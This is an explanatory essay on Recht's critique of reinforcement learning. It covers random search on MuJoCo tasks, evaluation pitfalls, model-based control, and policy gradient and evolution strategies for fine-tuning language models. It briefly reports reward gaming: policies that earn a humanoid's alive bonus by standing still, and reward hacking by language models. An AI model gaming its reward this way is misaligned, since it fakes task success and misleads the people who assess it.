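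ARS also learned from a different reward on four of the tasks. The standard reward for Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid includes a bonus for every step on which the robot has not fallen. The humanoid gets 5 points per step, so it can earn almost 5,000 by standing still for 1,000 steps, and ARS found policies that did this. Mania and colleagues therefore removed the bonus during training and restored it when they measured the final reward. They suggested that the bonus was there to help methods that take random actions, since those actions keep the robot moving anyway. The change was reasonable, but a person had to notice the problem and fix it. Removing the bonus can't explain all the results, because ARS also needed fewer rollouts than natural gradient and TRPO on HalfCheetah, which has no such bonus.

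Mania and colleagues argued that taking other methods' figures from published papers showed those methods in the best light, since researchers often fail to reproduce published results. But published results for the same method could differ widely. On Walker2d, TRPO reached a reward of 3,830 after about 4.8 million steps in tests by Salimans and colleagues, but only about 800 after 5 million in the SAC paper. ARS was slower than TRPO in the first comparison but earned about five times as much reward in the second. Differences between implementations may explain such gaps. Henderson and colleagues tested three implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah with networks of the same size and got average rewards of 1,939, 834 and 205.

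### What should count as sample complexity?

Sample complexity is the amount of data a method needs from the system to reach a given performance. Researchers usually measured it by counting the rollouts in a run with well-chosen settings. Mania and colleagues asked whether a fair count should also include the rollouts used to find those settings.

Mania and colleagues illustrated the problem with an algorithm that looks for the minimum of a function by following noisy measurements of its slope. If a researcher fixes the random seed, every trial starts with the same measurement. The researcher could then try about 1,000 step sizes and find one that lands within about 0.001 of the minimum in a single step. The same step size would probably fail on the next function, so this result would not show that the algorithm needs only one sample. Adding up the samples from all 1,000 trials would not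 show how many it needs in general either. They concluded that the number of samples is meaningful only across a family of problems, or for a clearly restricted class of algorithms.

ARS has the same problem. Its third feature adds a setting, b, and choosing b = N turns the feature off, so after tuning, the version with the feature can never look worse than the version without it. On Walker2d, the feature cut the reported number of rollouts by almost three-quarters, but that number excludes the rollouts used to choose b.

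Counting all the tuning could also mislead, because settings that work on many tasks need to be found only once. Mania and colleagues recommended tuning on some problem instances and evaluating on others, with many random seeds. They proposed LQR with unknown dynamics as a test, partly because new instances are easy to generate.

Recht was less careful on his blog, where he claimed that the slightly modified random search "outperforms all other methods" on the MuJoCo tasks. The HalfCheetah results in his own paper contradict this. Mania, Guy and Recht were more cautious in the version for NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, titled *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning*. They wrote in the abstract that more rigorous evaluation showed the usual assessments to be optimistic, and they acknowledged that linear policies and such a simple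 search might be limiting on harder tasks. However, they named only SAC as an exception on HalfCheetah in their summary, omitting DDPG and soft Q-learning.

Recht also concluded that "these MuJoCo demos are easy" and that conferences should stop using performance on them to decide which papers to accept. The evidence supports this better than it supports a ranking of methods. Linear policies can earn high rewards on all six tasks, and Recht noted that walking is difficult because of the contact between foot and ground, which MuJoCo smooths. He described the best humanoid's gait as "very goofy" and doubted that it would work on a real robot. Walker2d is easy in the sense that a simple policy solves it, but ARS failed to find such a policy four times out of five.

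### When policy gradient should win

In *Exploration in Action Space*, Vemula, Sun and Bagnell of Carnegie Mellon University agreed that random search often beats policy gradient and asked when it would not. Random search perturbs the policy's parameters, so its difficulty should grow with the number of parameters. Policy gradient perturbs the actions, and it can calculate how each parameter affects an action because the policy is known. Its difficulty should instead grow with the number of action dimensions multiplied by the length of the rollout.

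This explains why random search suits the MuJoCo tasks. On Walker2d, each action has 6 numbers and a rollout usually lasts 1,000 steps, so policy gradient searches over 6,000 numbers. A linear policy has one weight for each pair of action and state numbers, or 6 × 17 = 102. (Vemula and colleagues gave 17, but the conclusion is the same.)

They then tested cases where policy gradient should have the advantage. In the first, a neural network with 21,840 parameters had to identify a handwritten digit in a single step, for a reward of +1 or −1. REINFORCE, the basic form of policy gradient, did better than ARS. In the second, the learner had to fit a linear function of 10, 100 or 1,000 inputs. ARS took longer as the number of inputs grew, but REINFORCE did not.

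The third test was an LQR problem with 100 state variables and one action variable. REINFORCE consistently needed fewer samples than ARS in rollouts of up to 40 steps. Vemula and colleagues expected ARS to overtake it at about 100 steps, but this happened only at 160, where REINFORCE's results also varied greatly between seeds. The rule correctly predicted that longer rollouts would favor ARS but underestimated how long they had to be.

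A later paper by the same team, *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space* (Vemula, Sun and Bagnell, 2019), included tests on Swimmer and HalfCheetah. With linear policies and equal amounts of data, a simple method that perturbed actions did better in short rollouts, and ARS did better in long ones. The paper also proved upper bounds on the number of samples each method needs. The bound for random search grows with the square of the number of parameters, and the bound for perturbing actions grows with the fourth power of the rollout length. These upper bounds can't prove that either method is slower, but Tu and Recht's lower bounds confirm that rollout length matters for policy gradient on some linear systems.

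Random search may face an easier problem than the number of parameters suggests. Salimans and colleagues pointed out that giving a linear model every input twice doubles its parameters without making the problem harder. Random search then behaves exactly as before if the researcher halves the noise and the step size. They also got slightly better results on Atari games with a larger network. The comparison with REINFORCE is also weak evidence about methods such as SAC, which use learned value functions to get more from their data.

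### Planning with a known model

In the twelfth post, Recht pointed out that a model-based method had already controlled the MuJoCo humanoid in 2012. Model predictive control, or MPC, uses a model to plan a short way ahead, takes the first step of the plan, observes the result and plans again. Tassa, Erez and Todorov used it in *Synthesis and Stabilization of Complex Behaviors through Online Trajectory Optimization* to make the humanoid get up from any position and recover from large disturbances, without any training rollouts. Recht gave the speed as "7x real time", meaning that a standard PC needed seven seconds to compute one second of movement. In 2013, *An integrated system for real-time Model Predictive Control of humanoid robots*, by Erez, Lowrey and colleagues, described a system that ran in real time.

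The comparison favored MPC, which had the equations of the robot's motion, while ARS had to learn from rollouts. Recht argued that frequent replanning corrects many errors in the model, and said the 2012 controller kept the humanoid upright even when its model was poorly specified. This suggests MPC can tolerate errors in a model, but it doesn't show that a learner could obtain a good enough model from data. Still, anyone who trains a robot in a simulator already has a model of it, so MPC is a relevant alternative to more than 100,000 rollouts of random search.

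### Benchmarks and evaluation since 2018

Later results support the advice to evaluate methods on more than one set of tasks. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (2024) examined MBPO, a popular method that learns a model and uses it to help train SAC. MBPO does well on tasks from OpenAI Gym, which includes the six tasks above, but does significantly worse than SAC alone on the DeepMind Control Suite, even though the two collections have similar tasks and use the same physics engine.

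Results still vary between random seeds. *GzDRL* (2026) trained PPO on a hovering task in a simulator designed to give exactly repeatable results. Five runs with the same seed produced identical learning curves, but five runs with different seeds varied widely. Repeatable simulators make a particular run easier to check, but researchers still need many seeds to learn how a method usually performs.

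## How did researchers respond, and how have the claims fared since 2018?

Csaba Szepesvari, a theorist at the University of Alberta, made the case for reinforcement learning to control engineers in *Why you should work on reinforcement learning* (2018). He did not mention Recht on his slides, but he started from nearly the same definition of the problem. He described the field's approach as "minimal modeling, maximum computation" and judged that it had worked "a few times".

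One success was OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2, which beat amateur teams. It received about 20,000 numbers at each step of a 45-minute match. It trained on 256 graphics processors and 128,000 ordinary processor cores, playing 180 years' worth of games each day.

Another was a robot-grasping project at Google, whose researchers included Irpan. Seven robot arms practised on about 1,000 objects. The program used camera images to choose how to move the gripper and earned a reward for lifting something. After learning from 580,000 recorded attempts and 28,000 later ones, it succeeded 96% of the time on unfamiliar objects. This shows that a model-free method can work on a physical machine. However, it learned the values of actions and did not use policy gradient. It also needed about 83,000 recorded attempts per arm, which supports Recht's complaint about data.

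Szepesvari also showed an example in which learning a value function went badly wrong, and he explained the danger with a theorem that bounds how much reward a learner can lose by acting on a flawed value function. The bound multiplies the errors in each round of learning by 2γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99 the multiplier is 19,800, while the total discounted reward is at most 100 if the reward per step is at most 1. The guarantee is therefore useful only when the errors are tiny. In Szepesvari's account, the errors stayed small in the famous successes because of large networks, enormous amounts of data and gradual changes to the policy, which kept the training data relevant.

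He recommended reinforcement learning where a mathematical model is hard or impossible to write down, as with images and text, and where engineers have plenty of data and computing power and little need to verify the controller in advance. He listed learning in the physical world, transfer from simulators and the effective use of models among the hard problems. Recht could have accepted most of these points.

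Recht and Szepesvari disagreed over how to classify policy gradient. Recht called it a form of random search, while Szepesvari grouped REINFORCE with first-order methods, which follow a gradient. Both descriptions are fair, because REINFORCE estimates the gradient of the expected reward without differentiating the reward itself. The noise in the estimate matters more than the label, and Szepesvari called variance reduction the "name of the game".

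### Teaching and the survey's open problems

Soon after the series appeared, a Berkeley graduate course on optimization, EE227C, adopted Recht's view. Its *Lecture 20* took most of its second half from the posts and added an example based on the game Flappy Bird, in which a bird must stay off the ground with little effort. The lecture used random search to choose the four weights of a linear policy because it was even simpler than REINFORCE. One exercise for students was to rerun the program with different random seeds and see how much the result varied.

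In *Getting the hang of policy gradients by reframing optimization as RL*, Damek Davis, who later wrote a paper with Recht, credited him with an early version of the approach. Davis removed the dynamics and used policy gradient to search for a single number, 5, from noisy rewards. The search settled near 5 when the baseline was a moving average of past rewards, but it was highly unstable without a baseline. In another test, guesses within 0.5 of the target earned 1 and all others earned 0, and the search progressed slowly for a long time before it found the rewarding region.

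In his survey, Recht thanked readers for "lively debates on Twitter" and said he hoped critics would find their input in it. He closed with three research problems, one of which was to join perception to control so that a machine could act directly on camera images. The controller would then not know the exact state, which Recht said makes the problem exponentially harder. He favoured methods that first find good actions using the true state and then train a network to choose the same actions from sensor readings. The grasping project instead learned directly from images, which took hundreds of thousands of attempts.

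Another problem was adaptive control from a single run. Later regret proofs have answered much of this problem for LQR. The remaining problem was how machines should learn when people are involved. Researchers often treat a person as another optimizer with a cost function, but people are bad at stating their objectives, so the machine has to infer those objectives and will make mistakes.

Recht gave Part 14 and the survey's closing section the same title, "Towards Actionable Intelligence". In the survey he argued that any machine learning system in feedback with people is a reinforcement learning system, even if its designers don't think of it that way. One example is a social network that chooses posts based on its users' past clicks. He wanted engineers to take responsibility for the effects these systems have on the world.

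### Robots and their simulators

In *The Policy of Truth*, Recht made two claims that can be checked against later events. He wrote that policy gradient is "never a good idea", and that wherever it succeeds, a dramatically simpler and more robust algorithm will match or outperform it. The simpler algorithm he had in mind was not necessarily random search. After the cooling experiment, he wrote that he probably wouldn't use random search in his own data centre even if it was better than deep reinforcement learning.

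Much of robotics now trains policies in a simulator and then transfers them to real robots, an approach called sim2real. Eric Jang, in *Robots Must Be Ephemeralized* (2021), wrote that his team at Google used it extensively in nearly every area it studied, including walking, navigation and handling objects. Simulated trials are easier to repeat and raise fewer safety concerns, and they spare engineers from maintaining thousands of robots that wear out at different rates.

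Sim2real complicates the label "model-free" because engineers have already put the dynamics into the simulator, even if the learning algorithm never estimates them. Recht (2026) argued in *Reticulating Splines* that reinforcement learning for robots is therefore still optimal control, except that designers let the simulator compute the equations of motion instead of writing them down. A robot that walks after training in simulation shows that the method is useful, but not that a learner can do without a model.

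If the simulator is differentiable, designers can use a method that Recht traced to Arthur Bryson in 1962. They simulate a run, work backwards to find how each action affected the total cost, and adjust the actions accordingly. The same calculation, now called backpropagation, trains neural networks. It uses much more information than REINFORCE, which receives only the total reward of each run. But a walking robot's dynamics change abruptly whenever a foot touches the ground, which makes derivatives harder to use. In 2026 Recht allowed that designers might choose another policy optimization method when their simulator isn't differentiable, a softer position than "never a good idea".

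Methods based on explicit models have also done well on real robots. *Optimization-Based Control for Dynamic Legged Robots*, from the DAIR robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, credits them with part of a decade of "tremendous progress" in legged robots. Simplified models let these robots plan in real time. In a Berkeley doctoral thesis, Westenbroek found that reinforcement learning could produce nearly optimal controllers for complex robots, but considered it too unreliable for many practical uses. These assessments support Recht's preference for models, but they don't show that a simpler method would match every robot policy learned through reinforcement learning.

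### Policy gradient in language models

Language models are a harder case for Recht's claims, because policy gradient became a standard part of their training. Ivison subtitled his 2025 University of Washington lecture, *"Modern" RL for LMs*, "Scaling REINFORCE for the LM era". Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the basic procedure, in which the language model writes answers to a set of prompts, a separate reward model scores them, and the optimizer adjusts the language model's weights. For problems with checkable answers, a simple program can replace the reward model. In an example from Liu's *Fine-tuning LLMs via policy gradient algorithms*, a correct final answer earns 1 and a wrong or badly formatted one earns 0.

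This problem differs from the one Recht analysed because its dynamics are known exactly. The state is the text so far, the action is the next word or word fragment, and the next state is the text with that addition. Estimating the dynamics therefore has no benefit. They are unknown only when the model acts on something outside the text, such as a website or a person.

Random actions also suit language models better than they suit motors. Recht had pointed out that policy gradient needs probability distributions that are easy to sample from, easy to search by gradient methods, and able to come close to a definite choice. The usual random noise on a motor command can't come close to a definite choice unless its width can shrink to zero. A language model meets all three requirements, because it already gives every possible next fragment a probability and can put nearly all the probability on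 one of them.

Pretraining, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text, provides a good starting point. If the model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, a batch of 16 answers contains at least one correct answer 99.7% of the time, so there is nearly always a success to reinforce. If the chance of success were one in a million, only about one batch in 60,000 would contain a correct answer. Kakade showed that in a problem with S states and a reward that is hard to find, the gradient at a random starting policy is at most 2^(−S/2), which is about one millionth for 40 states.

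RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* describes the role of each training stage with AI researcher Yann LeCun's cake analogy, in which pretraining is the cake, training on example answers is the icing, and reinforcement learning is the cherry on top. It adds that reinforcement learning may take a larger share of the computing for agents, which carry out tasks over many steps.

Recht helped explain what these methods do. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) studied rewards that depend only on whether an answer is correct. Let p be the model's probability of answering a prompt correctly. On average, REINFORCE follows the gradient ∇p. Rejection sampling discards wrong answers and trains the model to make the correct ones more likely, so on average it follows ∇p/p, the gradient of log p.

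GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a popular method, draws several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For large groups, the average reward is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so the average direction is ∇p/√(p(1 − p)), the gradient of 2 arcsin √p. The table shows how strongly each method weights ∇p.

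| Chance of a correct answer | REINFORCE | GRPO | Rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 99% | 1 | 10 | 1.01 |

All three methods are designed to raise the chance of a correct answer, but they weight easy and hard prompts differently. GRPO's division by the standard deviation closely resembles the first feature of ARS. The analysis supports Recht's old view that policy gradient is ordinary optimization from samples, but not his conclusion that people should therefore never use it.

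A higher score after such training can still be misleading. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* discusses an experiment in which researchers rewarded a language model regardless of what it wrote. The share of answers in which the model reasoned by writing code rose from about 65% to over 90%. The rewards contained no information about which answers were good, so the training must have strengthened a habit the model already had.

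Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar effect in a simple choice problem with no language model. GRPO favoured the choices that were already more likely, while plain REINFORCE did not, as expected, since a reward that is independent of the choice gives an average update of zero. In their random-reward experiments with language models, GRPO and PPO could raise or lower reasoning performance considerably. That fits Recht's complaint that added tricks make these methods hard to judge, although here the simplest version of policy gradient behaved best.

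### Random search on billion-parameter models

Recht's second claim, that a simpler method always exists, gained some support from work on language models. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used random search to adjust every parameter of models with billions of parameters. It reported that random search outperformed established reinforcement learning programs in several respects, including handling long tasks and delayed rewards.

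A forum summary of the paper, *Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies*, says the method also needed less data and less tuning, gave more consistent results across random seeds, and was less prone to reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the reward. When the researchers rewarded short answers, for example, the model stayed close to its original behaviour.

The result is surprising because random search can need about n times as many iterations as gradient descent to adjust n parameters, according to a standard bound for smooth convex functions in the EE227C lecture. With a billion parameters, that would make the method useless. The number of parameters is probably a poor measure of difficulty here, as it was in Salimans and colleagues' example of duplicated inputs. After pretraining, many different small changes may improve the answers, so the search doesn't need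 to find one exact combination.

The comparison with reinforcement learning has the same weakness as the earlier ones on simulated robots, since its outcome depends on how well the researchers tuned each method. Qiu and colleagues described reinforcement learning as the dominant way to fine-tune language models. Their result makes random search a serious alternative for some tasks, which falls short of Recht's claim that a simpler method would do at least as well in every application.

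### Recht's views in 2026

Recht returned to these subjects in 2026 in blog posts for his graduate seminar, "Feedback, Learning, and Adaptation". He still regarded reinforcement learning as a branch of optimal control. In *Purposeful Predictions* (2026), he called sim2real a short conceptual step from the control theorist Rudolf Kalman's work on chemical plants in the 1950s. He also still believed in measuring a system before controlling it. In *Small World Models* (2026), he reported that every robotics student he had spoken to said time spent on system identification made their robots perform "infinitely better".

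In 2018 Recht asked whether a coarse model would be enough for real machines to learn quickly. He later answered in *Reticulating Splines* that "no one knows". He described a paper on autonomous driving in which a simple, inaccurate model of the car worked as well as a more detailed one. Feedback often corrects such errors, but small omissions from a model can be dangerous, and Recht singled out leaving out delays between a command and its effect.

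For example, suppose the model is x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) and the controller uses u = −x. Starting from 1, the model reaches zero in one step and stays there. If each command takes effect one step late, the real system goes through 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 and repeats forever. Without feedback, the two systems would look almost the same, because a single push would move both by the same amount, with the real system moving one step later.

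Robot designers often deal with uncertainty by randomly varying the simulator between runs, so that the policy works across a range of conditions, such as different values of friction. Recht objected that nobody knows the right distribution for such values, and that a policy can learn to exploit quirks of the simulator that don't exist in reality. Testing errors separately isn't enough, because a system that tolerates each error alone may become unstable when several occur together. In practice, he wrote, engineers deploy the robot, find out what went wrong, correct the simulator and train again. He noted with some irony that this had worked well so far.

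Recht's view of the alternatives has changed more than his view of reinforcement learning. The 2018 series offered robust control as a remedy for errors in a learned model. In 2026 he doubted that most small robotics demonstrations needed sophisticated robust control, though he made an exception for complex aerospace systems. In another seminar post he described optimal control as "merely one tool in the toolbox". In *At least it's an ethos?*, he no longer expected mathematics alone to make a machine dependable, and wrote that real robustness comes from engineering expertise and years of work in simulation and pilot programs. His seminar posts on simulation and models do not withdraw the claim that policy gradient is never a good idea.
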